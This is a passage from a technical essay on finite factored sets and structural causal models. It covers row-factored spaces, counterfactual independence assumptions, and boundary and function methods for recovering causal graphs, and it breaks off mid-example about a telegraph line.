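The named variables take a given combination of values exactly when each variable's selected row contains the right entry. If the rows are independent, the probability of the combination is a product with one term per variable, and a product of this form always fits the graph. The combination of rain, no sprinkler and wet grass has probability 0.3 · 1 · 0.9 = 0.27, which is the total probability of the two worlds that produced it in the noise construction.

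Garrabrant and colleagues also go in the other direction, starting from a distribution that fits the graph. They assign to each row the variable's conditional probabilities given that row's setting of the parents. By their lemma, this makes the correspondence one-to-one, so each distribution that fits the graph comes from exactly one factorizing distribution on the rows.

The lemma is false when some parent setting has probability zero. In the rain example, R=1 and S=1 never occur together, so the conditional probability of wet grass given this setting is 0/0. Row W₁₁ matters only in worlds with probability zero, so we can give it any probability p of containing a 1 without changing the distribution of R, S and W. An interval of distributions on the rows thus corresponds to one distribution on the graph. The lemma does hold when every parent setting has positive probability.

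Even without that restriction, every distribution that fits the graph comes from at least one distribution on the rows. To construct one, we can use the conditional probabilities where they are defined and fill the remaining rows arbitrarily. A combination of values with positive probability involves only rows where the conditional probabilities are defined, so its probability is correct. If a combination has probability zero, consider the first variable in causal order at which the values so far have joint probability zero. Its parents come earlier in the order, so their values have positive joint probability. The conditional probability in that row is therefore defined and equals zero, which makes the product zero whatever the arbitrary rows contain.

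The free number p affects how likely the grass is to be wet if someone forces the sprinkler on. On the 70% of days that are dry, W₀₁ would determine the state of the grass, which would be wet with probability 0.9. On the 30% that are rainy, W₁₁ would determine it, and the grass would be wet with probability p. The total probability of wet grass would be 0.63 + 0.3p, which can range from 63% to 93%. The original structural function for W corresponds to p = 0.9, and the alternative function, under which the grass is wet only if exactly one of rain and sprinkler is present, corresponds to p = 0.

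*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) has the same gap. It states that two acyclic SCMs with independent noise have the same interventional distributions if they have the same graph and the same observational distribution. The two sprinkler models are a counterexample. The statement is correct, at least for variables with finitely many values, if every setting of the parents also has positive probability.

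### Matching d-separation and ancestry

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three propositions about the construction.

- A distribution fits the graph if and only if the row-factored space is a model of it.
- Two sets of nodes are d-separated given a third if and only if they are structurally independent given it.
- For two different nodes, one is an ancestor of the other if and only if it comes strictly before the other in structural time.

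The error in the lemma does not affect these results. The proof about d-separation, for example, combines the theorems on d-separation and structural independence. This requires only that each distribution that fits the graph has at least one counterpart that factorizes over the rows, and vice versa.

The proposition about ancestry rests on the claim that a node's history consists of all its own rows and all the rows of its ancestors. The history can't contain more, because finding the node's value only requires looking up entries in those rows. To show that it contains all of them, take any row of an ancestor A of a node V. In some world the parents of A select this row. We can fill the other rows of that world so that each variable on a path from A to V copies changes in the variable before it and ignores its other parents. Changing the entry in the chosen row then changes V. The argument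 works because the rows of a world can represent any function, but it requires each variable to have at least two possible values.

This explains why the match is exact here and was not in the noise construction. In the cancellation example, the history of V₃ did not include the noise of its parent V₁. The row-factored space for the same graph contains worlds in which the two contributions of V₁ to V₃ cancel and worlds in which they don't, so the row of V₁ belongs to the history of V₃. (Mayer repeats the result on ancestry but reverses its direction, apparently by a slip: the variable with the smaller history is the ancestor.)

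Garrabrant and colleagues use the construction to argue that factored spaces are more expressive than graphs. They call a graph a perfect map of a distribution if its d-separations are exactly the distribution's independences, and they define a perfect map among factored-set models in the same way. If a distribution has a graph as a perfect map, the graph's row-factored space is one too, but some distributions have a factored-set model as a perfect map and no graph. Their example is a single factor with the values 0, 1 and 2, where X₁ is the factor itself and X₂ records whether it is above 0. Given X₁, X₂ is constant and therefore independent of itself, but no graph can d-separate a node from itself by conditioning on another node.

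That counterexample depends on comparing a variable with itself. If we compare only disjoint sets of nodes, as is usual, the graph X₁ → X₂ is a perfect map whenever the two variables are dependent. The example of a list of numbers, its mean and a noisy reading of the mean is more convincing, because no graph is a perfect map for it even when we compare only disjoint sets.

### The independence on rainy days

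In the noise construction, S and W were structurally independent given R=1, because the sensor keeps the sprinkler off in the rain, but they are not structurally independent in the row-factored space. Given R=1, the sprinkler's history is {S₁}. Either W₁₀ or W₁₁ determines whether the grass is wet, depending on the sprinkler, so the grass's history is {S₁, W₁₀, W₁₁}, and the two histories share S₁.

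The graph contains the arrow R → S but no information about the sensor, so the space must allow for every way the sprinkler could respond to rain, including running only when it rains. The distribution in the table still makes S and W independent on rainy days, but only because S₁ contains a 1 with probability exactly zero. If the sensor failed once in a thousand rainy days, and W₁₀ and W₁₁ had different probabilities, S and W would no longer be independent on those days.

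Another independence from the noise construction does still hold. The row S₀ records whether the sprinkler would run on a dry day, which the timer U₂ determined in that construction. Given R=1, no variable uses S₀, so S₀ is structurally independent of W, and wet grass on a rainy day is still no evidence about the timer.

Someone who knows about the sensor can restore the lost independence by shrinking S₁ to the single value 0. Given R=1, the sprinkler is then constant and has an empty history. But this requires a fact about the structural function that is not in the graph.

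### Rows and response functions

Applying the noise construction to a particular SCM produces the row-factored space. In this SCM, each variable's noise is a complete response table, and the structural function only looks up the entry for the parents' values. Balke and Pearl proposed such noise variables in 1994 and called them response functions. De Lara explains that their purpose was to bound counterfactual probabilities when only the graph and its probabilities are known.

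If X and Y are binary variables with an arrow from X to Y, then Y has four possible response functions: always 0, always 1, the same as X, and the opposite of X. We can describe each one by its two rows, Y₀ and Y₁, which give the value of Y when X is 0 and when X is 1. For instance, "the same as X" has Y₀ = 0 and Y₁ = 1.

A factored space can treat the response function of each variable as one factor or split it into rows. Both choices give the same set of worlds. In the rain example, treating each response function as one factor gives three factors with 2, 4 and 16 values, so there are again 2 · 4 · 16 = 128 worlds. But a distribution factorizes over the rows only if the rows of each variable are independent, whereas they may depend on one another when the whole response function is one factor.

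Splitting the response functions into independent rows reduces the number of free parameters. With X → Y, the distribution of X takes one parameter and a distribution over the four response functions takes three, for a total of four. With independent rows, Y₀ and Y₁ take one parameter each, so the total is three. The observed distribution of X and Y also has three free parameters, so if X takes both values, data on X and Y can fully determine the distributions of the independent rows but leave one parameter of the distribution over response functions undetermined. In the rain example, the model has 1 + 3 + 15 = 19 parameters with response functions and 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 with independent rows.

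The propositions of Garrabrant and colleagues hold without splitting each response function into rows, which adds the assumption that the rows of one variable are independent. If each response function is a single factor, every factorizing distribution still produces a distribution that fits the graph, and every distribution that fits the graph arises this way, so d-separation still matches structural independence. A node's history consists of its own response function and those of its ancestors, so ancestry still matches strict structural time.

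Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, attribute to Halpern and Richardson a result that supports this conclusion. For SCMs with response functions, the independences implied by d-separation all hold if and only if the response functions of different variables are independent. The result places no condition on the rows within one response function.

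### Three games with the same records

Suppose a player makes a choice X by tossing a coin, and then wins (Y = 1) or loses. The probability of winning is one half whatever the choice is. Here are three games that fit this description.

- In the hat game, the player chooses one of two hats, and a fair coin U decides whether she wins. The hat makes no difference, so Y = U.
- In the guessing game, she calls heads or tails and wins if she is wrong about a fair coin U. With heads as 0 and tails as 1, Y = X ⊕ U.
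- In the two-coin game, two fair coins lie under two cups. She chooses a cup and wins if the coin under it shows 1. The coins are Y₀ and Y₁, which are independent rows.

In all three games, each of the four combinations of X and Y has probability 0.25. Every intervention also has the same effect in all three, since forcing the player's choice leaves her with an even chance of winning. But if she chose X=0 and lost, would she have won by choosing X=1?

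| | Y₀ and Y₁ | Probability that Y₀ = 0 and Y₁ = 1 | Chance that a player who lost with X=0 would have won with X=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat game | Always equal | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing game | Always opposite | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two-coin game | Independent | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The hat game's function ignores X, so the game arguably has no arrow from X to Y. But a game that follows the guessing game's rule once in a thousand rounds and the hat game's rule otherwise does have the arrow, and its entry in the third column is 0.0005. Mixing the two rules in other proportions gives any number from 0 to 0.5. The graph and the probabilities do not determine this number, but the row-factored space sets it to 0.25.

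A larger sample would not help. Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, use this type of quantity, the probability that Y has one value under one setting of X and a different value under another, as their example of a counterfactual that no randomized experiment can measure. (Some counterfactuals are accessible, such as how people who would naturally choose one diet would fare on another.) They also describe a graphical model for counterfactuals, the counterfactual Bayesian network. For a cause X with two effects Z and Y, it requires

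P(X, Z₀, Z₁, Y₀, Y₁) = P(X) · P(Z₀, Z₁) · P(Y₀, Y₁).

The rows of Z are independent of the rows of Y, but Z₀ and Z₁ may depend on each other, and so may Y₀ and Y₁. This corresponds to using whole response functions as factors. The row-factored space splits the last two terms into P(Z₀) · P(Z₁) · P(Y₀) · P(Y₁).

### De Lara's case for an explicit choice

De Lara argues that the dependence between counterfactual outcomes is an arbitrary choice that no data can refute, and that it should therefore be explicit in the model. His main example is a medical trial in which the dose t ranges from 0 to 10. At each dose, health is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean 10 · sin(πt/14). Alice received a dose of 4, where the mean is 7.8, and had a health score of 5. What would her score have been at a dose of 6, where the mean is 9.7?

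The trial gives the population average at each dose but doesn't determine the answer for Alice. De Lara gives three SCMs that agree on every observation and intervention. We can add independent rows as a fourth possibility.

| How outcomes at the two doses are related | Alice's health at dose 6 |
|---|---|
| Patients keep their rank | 6.9 |
| The ranking reverses | 12.6 |
| Correlation of 0.61 | 8.0 on average |
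| Independent | 9.7 on average |

(The correlation comes from De Lara's formula with a minus sign that is missing from the printed exponent.) Under independence, Alice's poor result at the lower dose doesn't affect the answer, which is the population average. If the ranking reverses, some patients would be worse off with the larger dose even though it helps on average.

The usual equation for such a model, health = mean + noise, implies that patients keep their rank. De Lara observes that changing its coefficients alters the observable distributions but not the ranking assumption. He instead uses response functions, where the noise of the outcome is the patient's entire dose-response curve, drawn from a distribution over curves. For each dose, one first finds the increasing function that turns a standard normal variable into the outcome's known distribution. One then chooses how the normal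 variables for different doses depend on one another. Patients keep their rank if these variables are all equal, and the rows are independent if the variables are independent. The interventional probabilities are the same in both cases.

The choice is partly constrained. De Lara shows that, in an acyclic SCM with independent noise, the counterfactual outcomes of different variables must satisfy a Markov condition with respect to the graph. The dependence within each variable's response function remains open.

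The row construction also fails for continuous doses. De Lara requires the random curve to be measurable jointly in the dose and the random outcome, because otherwise the patient's health at the dose she actually received may not be a well-defined random variable. A separate, independent row for each real number between 0 and 10 can't meet this requirement. If it could, the average of the patient's deviations from the mean over any interval of doses would have variance zero, which would force the deviations to be zero at almost every dose. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by working with finite sets. Continuous parents require curves whose values at neighbouring doses are related.

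### Galhotra and Halpern's case for independent rows

Galhotra and Halpern defend independent rows as a way to answer counterfactual questions in causal Bayesian networks. Such a network has a graph and a table of conditional probabilities for each node, but no structural functions. It determines the probability that Y is 0 and the probability that Y would be 1 under do(X=1), but not the probability that both hold.

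Pearl had suggested computing counterfactuals in such a network by updating only the root nodes on the evidence and then running the altered network. Galhotra and Halpern credit Beckers with showing in 2023 that this is wrong. In their example, a root node is always 1, Y copies it, and X is a fair coin toss when Y is 1. Suppose we observe X=1 and make no intervention. The evidence can't change the root, so the procedure tosses the coin again and gives X=1 a probability of one half instead of 1. This happens because the network has no place to record the result of the toss. In a row-factored space the result is an entry in the world, and conditioning on X=1 fixes it.

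Galhotra and Halpern's solution uses what they call a complete combination of conditional events, which chooses a value for every node under each setting of its parents. For the binary chain U → X → Y, this takes one choice for U, two for X and two for Y. These five binary choices give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which are exactly the worlds of the chain's row-factored space. Galhotra and Halpern prove that each combination settles the truth of every statement about values and interventions, including statements with nested "and", "or" and "not". If all the choices are independent, each combination has a definite probability, and so does every such statement. All SCMs with the same graph, the same tables and independent rows therefore agree on every counterfactual.

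The practical attraction is that one can compute counterfactual probabilities from ordinary records. An example is the probability of necessity, the chance that an outcome would not have happened without its cause, given that both happened. Galhotra and Halpern show that, with independent rows, one can compute it in three steps:

1. Take the cases in which both the cause and the outcome occurred, and divide them by the values of the outcome's other parents.
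2. For each group, find how often the outcome fails to occur without the cause.
3. Average these rates, weighting them by the size of each group.

In the hospital from the opening example, five in six patients who got the medicine and recovered were severe cases, and one in six was a mild case. Without the medicine, 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild cases fail to recover. The probability of necessity is therefore 5/6 · 80% + 1/6 · 20% = 70%.

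The hospital's actual SCM, in which recovery depends on toughness, gives a different probability of necessity. A severe patient who recovered with the medicine had a 60% chance of not recovering without it. For a mild patient the chance is 1/9, and the weighted average is 52%. Over all possible dependences between the rows, the probability of necessity ranges from 52% to 87%. The toughness model is at the bottom of this range because the same toughness score helps a patient with and without the medicine.

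Independent rows give the wrong answer here because toughness is a hidden variable that affects the outcome under several settings of the outcome's parents. Galhotra and Halpern note that the independence assumption can fail in such cases. They consider it appropriate when all the parents of a variable, including the exogenous ones, are observable and screen it off from everything else. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) describes this as observable exogenous variables combined with causal completeness, and concentrates on causally complete models.

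If the hospital measured toughness and added it to the graph as a parent of recovery, the assumption would be harmless. Severity, medicine and toughness together determine whether a patient recovers, so every row for recovery would contain a fixed value, and constants are always independent. The three-step calculation would then give 52%, the same as the SCM. In the guessing game, making the coin a second parent of Y also makes the rows constants, so a player who lost would certainly have won with the other call.

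The hard case lies between these extremes, when the graph includes all known causes and some randomness remains. Galhotra and Halpern build on Pearl's principle that mechanisms are autonomous, meaning that one can change one mechanism without changing the others. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly appeal to a principle of independent mechanisms when they remark that independent factors suit the spirit of causal modelling. Autonomy is a reason to make the response functions of different variables independent, but the response of recovery to the medicine is a single mechanism, even though it has several rows. Splitting it into independent rows requires a reason to think that the remaining randomness would be drawn afresh under each setting, as with the coins under the two cups.

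Without such a reason, it is safer to keep each response function as one factor. This preserves d-separation and ancestry, and it gives a range, such as 52% to 87%, instead of the single figure, 70%, that independent rows would give.

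## Recovering a graph from a factorization for given variables

The row-factor construction turns a graph into a factored space. Recovering a graph from a factored space requires a list of variables as well as the space, because every function on the space is a variable and only a few of them can be nodes. Given this list, we can build a graph in three steps.

1. Find the history of each variable on the list.
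2. Put the variables in an order that respects structural time: if one variable is strictly before another, it comes earlier in the order.
3. Go through the order and choose each variable's parents from among the earlier variables.

All arrows run from earlier variables to later ones, so the graph has no loops. In the eight-world space for rain (R), the sprinkler (S) and wet grass (W), the histories are {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, so the only possible order is R, S, W.

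Structural time often leaves some variables unordered, even a cause and its effect. Suppose a shop gets bread on some days (factor 1) and milk on some days (factor 2). A clerk puts up a sign when there is bread but sometimes makes a mistake (factor 3). The delivery as a whole has the history {1, 2} and the sign has the history {1, 3}. The delivery affects the sign, but it is not before the sign in structural time, because the sign does not depend on the milk. *From Finite Factors to Bayes Nets* describes this as a major difference from graphs, since in a factored set "no information is allowed to be lost".

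The third step can use either of two tests for parents. One looks only at independences and the other looks for structural functions.

### The boundary method

In *Causal Networks*, Verma and Pearl (2013) build a graph from a list of independences. For each variable, they take a set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the other earlier variables. They call this set a tail boundary and use it as the variable's parents. We can apply the procedure to a factored space by using structural independence and choosing a boundary from which we can't remove any variable.

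In the rain example, the sprinkler shares factor 1 with the rain, so R becomes its parent. The wet grass needs both R and S:

- With no parents, W would have to share no factor with R or S, but it shares factors with both.
- R alone is not a boundary, because on dry days S has the history {2} and W has {2, 3}.
- S alone is not a boundary, because given S=0, R has the history {1, 2} and W has {1, 2, 3}.

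The result is the original graph.

In a graph built by the boundary method, every d-separation is a structural independence, so it holds whatever the probabilities of the factors. If the boundaries are as small as possible, removing any arrow would create a d-separation that is not a structural independence. Verma and Pearl prove both statements for every semigraphoid, which is an independence relation that obeys four rules.

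| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | X is independent of Y given Z | Y is independent of X given Z |
| Decomposition | X is independent of (Y, W) given Z | X is independent of Y given Z |
| Weak union | X is independent of (Y, W) given Z | X is independent of W given (Y, Z) |
| Contraction | X is independent of Y given Z, and of W given (Y, Z) | X is independent of (Y, W) given Z |

Statistical independence satisfies these rules under any distribution. Structural independence is statistical independence under all factorizing distributions, so it satisfies them too.

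The proof adds the variables one at a time. Let N be the last variable, and suppose the guarantee holds for the graph without N. If the full graph d-separates N from Y given Z, no parent of N is in Y. Let B be the parents of N that are outside Z. The graph also d-separates B from Y given Z, since any open walk from Y to a parent in B would continue along the arrow to N. B is therefore independent of Y given Z by the guarantee for the smaller graph. By the choice of N's parents and weak union, N is independent of Y given B and Z. Contraction and decomposition then imply that N is independent of Y given Z. The remaining cases, such as when N is a conditioning variable, take similar steps.

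Structural independence also satisfies a fifth rule, composition, which statistical independence does not. Under composition, if X is independent of Y given Z and of W given Z, then X is independent of the pair (Y, W) given Z. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. If we encrypt a message by flipping each bit where a string of fair random bits has a 1, the message is statistically independent of the string and of the encrypted text individually, but the string and the encrypted text together reveal it. In the factored space, the encrypted text shares factors with the message, so the two are not structurally independent and composition still holds. Because of composition, we can check a boundary against the other earlier variables one at a time.

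If some graph matches all the independences exactly, the boundary method produces it when given an order that follows the graph's arrows and each variable's parents as its boundary. But Verma and Pearl count up to n! · 2ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᐟ² combinations of orders and boundaries for n variables, which is more than 10²⁰ for ten variables. Structural time rules out many of the orders.

### The function method

The function method looks directly for an SCM's functions and independent noise. A factor is new for a variable X if it is in X's history but not in the history of any earlier variable. The method succeeds at X if the earlier variables and the new factors together determine X. The parents of X are then a smallest set of earlier variables that, together with the new factors, determines X.

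If the method succeeds at every variable, it gives an SCM. Each variable's new factors are its noise, and the function we found for it is its structural function. No factor is new for two variables, so the noise variables are independent whenever the distribution factorizes. The graph of this SCM therefore has the same guarantee as a graph from the boundary method.

In the rain example, factor 1 is new for R, factor 2 for S and factor 3 for W. The method recovers the original structural functions, except that it does not determine what W would be if the sprinkler ran in the rain.

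When the function method succeeds, both methods allow the same choices of parents. Suppose the earlier variables and the new factors determine X, and let Q be a set of earlier variables. Then Q is a boundary for X exactly when Q and the new factors determine X.

- If Q and the new factors determine X, then once we know Q, only the new factors can still change X. They are independent of all the earlier variables, so Q is a boundary.
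- If Q is a boundary, X is independent of the other earlier variables given Q under every factorizing distribution. Choose one that fixes the new factors and gives every combination of the remaining factors a positive probability. Under this distribution, X is a function of the earlier variables. If it is also independent of them given Q, it must be constant given Q. So Q determines X for these values of the new factors, and the same argument works for any other values.

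The methods can therefore differ only where the function method fails.

### Two colleagues and a late train

Anna and Bo take the same train to work. The train is late on half of all days (C = 1), and each of them oversleeps on one day in five (U₁ = 1 for Anna, U₂ = 1 for Bo), all independently. Each is late for work if the train is late or if they overslept:

A = U₁ or C, B = U₂ or C.

The two histories share the factor C, so A and B are not structurally independent. Each history also contains a factor that the other lacks, so neither variable is before the other, and we have to choose an order.

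If we put Anna first, the boundary method draws A → B. Its guarantee holds trivially, because a graph of two nodes joined by an arrow has no d-separations. But the graph gives a wrong answer about interventions. Anna is late with probability 1 − 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.6, and both are late with probability 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.52. Bo is therefore late on 0.52/0.6 = 86.7% of the days when Anna is late. Since A has no parents in the graph, the graph predicts the same 86.7% under do(A=1). If someone talked Anna into arriving late every day, though, neither the train nor Bo's sleep would change, so he would still be late on 60% of days.

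If Bo comes first, the method draws B → A. This graph gives the right answer for do(A=1), but it predicts that Anna would be late on 86.7% of days under do(B=1), while the true figure is again 60%.

The function method fails in both orders. With Anna first, the new factors for A are U₁ and C, which leaves only U₂ as a new factor for B. But A and U₂ do not determine B. If Anna is late and Bo did not oversleep, Bo is late when the train was late and on time when Anna was late only because she overslept. With Bo first, the same problem arises for A.

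The failure indicates a hidden common cause, C. Garrabrant compares variables with disjoint histories to nodes that have no common ancestor. Here the histories of A and B overlap at C, which is missing from the list. If we add C to the list and put it first, both methods draw C → A and C → B.

### What a failure means

The function method can fail in one order even when there is no hidden common cause. In the shop, it fails if the sign comes before the delivery in the order, because the sign and the milk do not determine whether there was bread, but it succeeds if the delivery comes first.

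In the earlier cancellation example, whether the function method works depends on the order of the variables. The example has V₁ = U₁, V₂ = V₁ ⊕ U₂ and V₃ = V₁ ⊕ V₂ ⊕ U₃, which simplifies to U₂ ⊕ U₃. The histories are {1}, {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so structural time requires only that V₁ come before V₂. In the order V₁, V₂, V₃, the method recovers the original SCM. In the order V₁, V₃, V₂, it fails at V₂, because V₂ has no new factors and is not a function of V₁ and V₃.

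The boundary method also works in the order V₁, V₃, V₂, where it gives the graph V₁ → V₂ ← V₃. This graph implies only that V₁ and V₃ are independent, which exactly matches the structural independences of the three variables. The original graph joins every pair, so it implies no independences. A graph can match the independences exactly and still be wrong about the causes, as this one is, because it reverses the original arrow V₂ → V₃ and omits V₁ → V₃.

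If the function method fails in every order, no acyclic SCM on the listed variables has the factors as its noise with each factor entering only one function. If there were such an SCM, we could take the variables in its causal order. As the noise construction showed, a variable's history contains only its own noise and that of its ancestors, so each variable's own noise would be absent from all earlier histories. Each variable would then be a function of earlier variables and of factors that no earlier variable uses, and the method would succeed in that order. When every order fails, some factor must therefore enter at least two structural functions, which makes it a hidden common cause.

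Even when the function method succeeds, there may be a hidden common cause. In the cancellation example, V₃ might depend on U₂ directly, as in the reduced form U₂ ⊕ U₃. Then U₂ would be a common cause of V₂ and V₃, and intervening on V₂ would not affect V₃. The factored space is the same whether or not V₃ depends on U₂ directly. The function method gives an SCM without hidden common causes if one exists, but taking that SCM to be the true one also assumes that there are no hidden common causes.

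### When structural time gives the causal order

In a purely probabilistic model, where each variable depends on its own noise, it is enough to try the orders that respect structural time. By Mayer's lemma, if one variable in such a model is before another in structural time, it is an ancestor of the other. The causal order therefore respects structural time, so the function method will succeed in at least one of these orders.

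Without the condition, structural time can give the wrong order. Suppose one factor is the amount of rain (none, light or heavy) and another is whether it is windy. A diary entry D records both, and someone computes a variable R from the diary, which is 1 if there was any rain. R has a smaller history than D, so structural time puts R first. The function method fails in that order because R and the wind do not determine D, which also records whether the rain was light or heavy. The method succeeds with D first, since D determines R. Mayer's lemma doesn't apply because R has no noise of its own. If some variables on the list may be exact functions of others, we should also try orders that go against structural time.

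In *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, Wache (2022) treats "strictly before" as a causal arrow. In her example, X and Y are bits, and the factors are X and Z, where Z is 1 if the bits differ. X has history {X} and Y has history {X, Z}, so she draws the arrow X → Y. The function method gives the same arrow, because Y = X ⊕ Z. In the diary example, her rule would give an arrow from a summary to the record it summarizes.

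In both examples, one variable's history contains one factor and the other's contains two, but the function method succeeds in structural order in only one of them. Knowing which variables share factors is therefore not enough to find a causal graph. This limits what one can learn from diagrams of overlapping factors, such as those in *Finite Factored Sets to Bayes Nets Part 2*, unless one also knows how each variable depends on its factors.

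### From a graph to row factors and back

We can always recover a graph from the node variables on its row-factored space. We use structural independence to find which nodes are adjacent and structural time to find the directions of the arrows.

We recover the adjacencies using a standard lemma, found in *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (2013), that two nodes are adjacent exactly when no set of other nodes d-separates them. If an arrow joins them, that arrow is a walk with no nodes in between, so conditioning on other nodes can't close it. If no arrow joins them, at least one of them, say v, is not an ancestor of the other. The other node is then a non-descendant of v and not one of its parents, so the parents of v d-separate the two. In the row-factored space, d-separation between nodes is the same as structural independence, so we can draw a line between two variables exactly when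 no set of the other variables makes them structurally independent.

We find the directions from structural time, since in this space one node is an ancestor of another exactly when it comes strictly before it. An arrow u → v makes u an ancestor of v, so u comes strictly before v, and not the reverse. We can therefore point every line from the earlier variable to the later one, which completes the proof.

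Neither d-separation nor structural time alone determines the graph. The graphs X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z have the same d-separations. *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* proves that two graphs have the same d-separations exactly when they have the same adjacencies and the same colliders whose two parents are not adjacent. Structural time alone can't distinguish X → Y → Z from the same graph with an added arrow X → Z, since X is an ancestor of Z in both. Mayer remarks that d-separation and ancestry together determine the whole graph.

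The boundary method and the function method also return the original graph from its row-factored space when the variables are taken in any order that respects structural time. A node's parents are a boundary for it, and no boundary can omit a parent, because nothing separates a node from its parent. The function method succeeds because each node is a function of its parents and its own rows, and no earlier variable depends on those rows. Since it succeeds, it must choose the same parents as the boundary method.

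The noise construction does not guarantee this kind of round trip. In the cancellation example, drawing a line between each inseparable pair would omit the line between V₁ and V₃, and structural time would not give a direction for the line between V₂ and V₃. The function method is more reliable here. Applied in the causal order, it recovers the original graph if each structural function depends on all its listed inputs and every combination of values of the named variables occurs in some world. If some combinations never occur, it may miss an arrow. Suppose the sprinkler affected the grass only when it rained. Because the sensor keeps the sprinkler off in the rain, this effect would not occur in any world, and the method would leave out S → W.

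### When no graph fits exactly

Both methods can give a graph that omits some of the structural independences, and in some cases every graph omits some. The three-valued counterexample from Garrabrant and colleagues does not prove the second claim, because it compares a variable with itself, and *On the Logic of Causal Models* (2013) defines d-separation only for disjoint sets of nodes.

Adding one variable fixes the counterexample. Let X₁ be the amount of rain, again with the values none, light and heavy, and let X₂ be 1 if there is any rain. Let X₃ = X₂ ⊕ U₂ be the reading of a rain detector, where U₂ is a second factor that is 1 when the detector makes a mistake. These variables have the same pattern as the list of numbers, its mean and the noisy reading. X₃ is structurally independent of X₁ given X₂, and of X₂ given X₁, but not of the pair (X₁, X₂), so no graph fits.

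The obstacle is again the intersection axiom. Under this axiom, if X is independent of Y given (Z, W), and of Z given (Y, W), then X is independent of (Y, Z) given W. D-separation always satisfies the axiom for disjoint sets of nodes. Statistical independence satisfies it when every combination of values has positive probability. That condition fails when one variable is an exact function of another. For example, heavy rain never occurs together with "no rain".

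The intersection axiom also matters for the boundary method, because it would give each variable a unique smallest boundary for a given order. Without it, the detector has two smallest boundaries, {X₁} and {X₂}. With the amount of rain first in the order, we can draw either of two graphs:

- X₂ ← X₁ → X₃, which represents the independence given X₁ but not the one given X₂;
- X₁ → X₂ → X₃, which represents the independence given X₂ but not the one given X₁.

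The function method works with either choice, so it can't be used to decide between them. Verma and Pearl prove that the graphs from all orders and all boundaries together represent every independence, even when no single graph does.

They also describe a way to represent more independences in one graph. We mark each node that is an exact function of its parents, and we count a walk as closed if the conditioning variables determine any node on it. In X₁ → X₂ → X₃, the amount of rain determines X₂, so conditioning on the amount of rain closes the walk from X₂ to X₃ and gives the missing independence. This works only if the endpoints of a walk count as nodes on it. Garrabrant and colleagues claim that such a criterion does not cover their example of a list of numbers and its mean, but it does under this convention.

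Even so, Mayer points out that the criterion uses only the fact that a node is an exact function of its parents, not which function it is. Let X and Y be two independent coin flips, M = X ⊕ Y and N = M ⊕ Y. Then N always equals X, so it is independent of Y. But the graph has an arrow from Y to N, which the criterion treats as a connection.

Exact functions can also give two variables the same history. Structural time then doesn't determine the direction of the arrow between them, and the boundary method draws it from whichever variable we put first. The function method may succeed in both orders, only one, or neither.

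| Two variables with the same history | First variable placed first | Second variable placed first |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Celsius; the same temperature in Fahrenheit | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Amount of rain; whether it rains | Succeeds | Fails |
| Whether two coins match; whether both show 1 | Fails | Fails |

Ties can't occur in a purely probabilistic SCM. In the first two rows, one variable is an exact function of the other and has no noise of its own. In the last row, both coins are hidden common causes.

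A hidden common cause can also prevent an exact fit when no variable on the list is an exact function of the others. Suppose we still don't observe the train but do record whether Anna and Bo overslept. Whether Anna overslept is structurally independent of whether Bo is late. No set of the other variables separates Anna's oversleeping from her lateness, her lateness from Bo's, or Bo's lateness from his oversleeping, so the graph must have a line between each of these pairs. *An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies Has a Causal Explanation* (2013) explains how to direct such lines. If two nodes are independent with nothing given and share a neighbour, the neighbour must be a collider, since otherwise the walk through it would be open. Anna's lateness is therefore a collider, so the line between her lateness and Bo's must point to hers. By the same argument, it must also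 point to Bo's. No graph fits, because a line can't point both ways.

The boundary method still produces a graph. If we place the two oversleeping variables first, then Anna's lateness and then Bo's, the method draws an arrow from Anna's oversleeping to Bo's lateness, although the two are independent. The arrow is necessary because, once we know that Anna is late, learning that she overslept makes a late train, and therefore Bo's lateness, less likely.

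## How the choice of variables changes the recovered graph

A factored space built from an SCM doesn't mark which of its functions were the SCM's named variables. To recover a graph, we have to specify the variables again, and different choices give different graphs.

### Four lists on one space

The space of two independent coins has factors U₁ and U₂. The variable X = U₁ is the first coin, Y = U₂ is the second, and their parity, Z = X ⊕ Y, is 1 when the coins differ. The histories are {1} for X, {2} for Y and {1, 2} for Z. The recovery procedure from the previous section gives a different result for each list of variables.

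| List | Recovered graph | Structural functions |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y | No arrow | X = U₁, Y = U₂ |
| X, Z | X → Z | X = U₁, Z = X ⊕ U₂ |
| Y, Z | Y → Z | Y = U₂, Z = Y ⊕ U₁ |
| X, Y, Z | X → Z ← Y | X = U₁, Y = U₂, Z = X ⊕ Y |

If we list only X and Z, the second coin serves as Z's own noise. Adding Y to the list turns that noise into a node, and Z becomes an exact function of its two parents. Any two of the three variables determine the third, so all four lists carry the same information, and missing information can't explain why the graphs differ.

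Many other lists are possible, since fourteen of the fifteen variables on this space are non-constant and give 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 non-empty lists. Of the fourteen, X and Y stand out in the grid because only they have a single factor in their histories. In Filan's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Garrabrant calls the factors a preferred basis from which one builds up everything else. But he means them to be independent sources of randomness, like the noise terms of an SCM, not the nodes of a graph, so the grid can't replace the list.

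### Two causal models with the same functions of the noise

Even with the right list of variables, we may not recover the original SCM. Suppose X is a bit sent along a telegraph line, and Z is the bit that arrives. Here are two ways to add a third variable, Y.

- In the report model, a fault on the line (U₂ = 1) sometimes flips the bit. A device then compares the two bits and reports whether they differ. The functions are X = U₁, Z = X ⊕ U₂ and Y = Z ⊕ X.
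- In the switch model, someone sets a switch before the bit goes out, and the line flips the bit if the switch is on. The functions are X = U₁, Y = U₂ and Z = X ⊕ Y.

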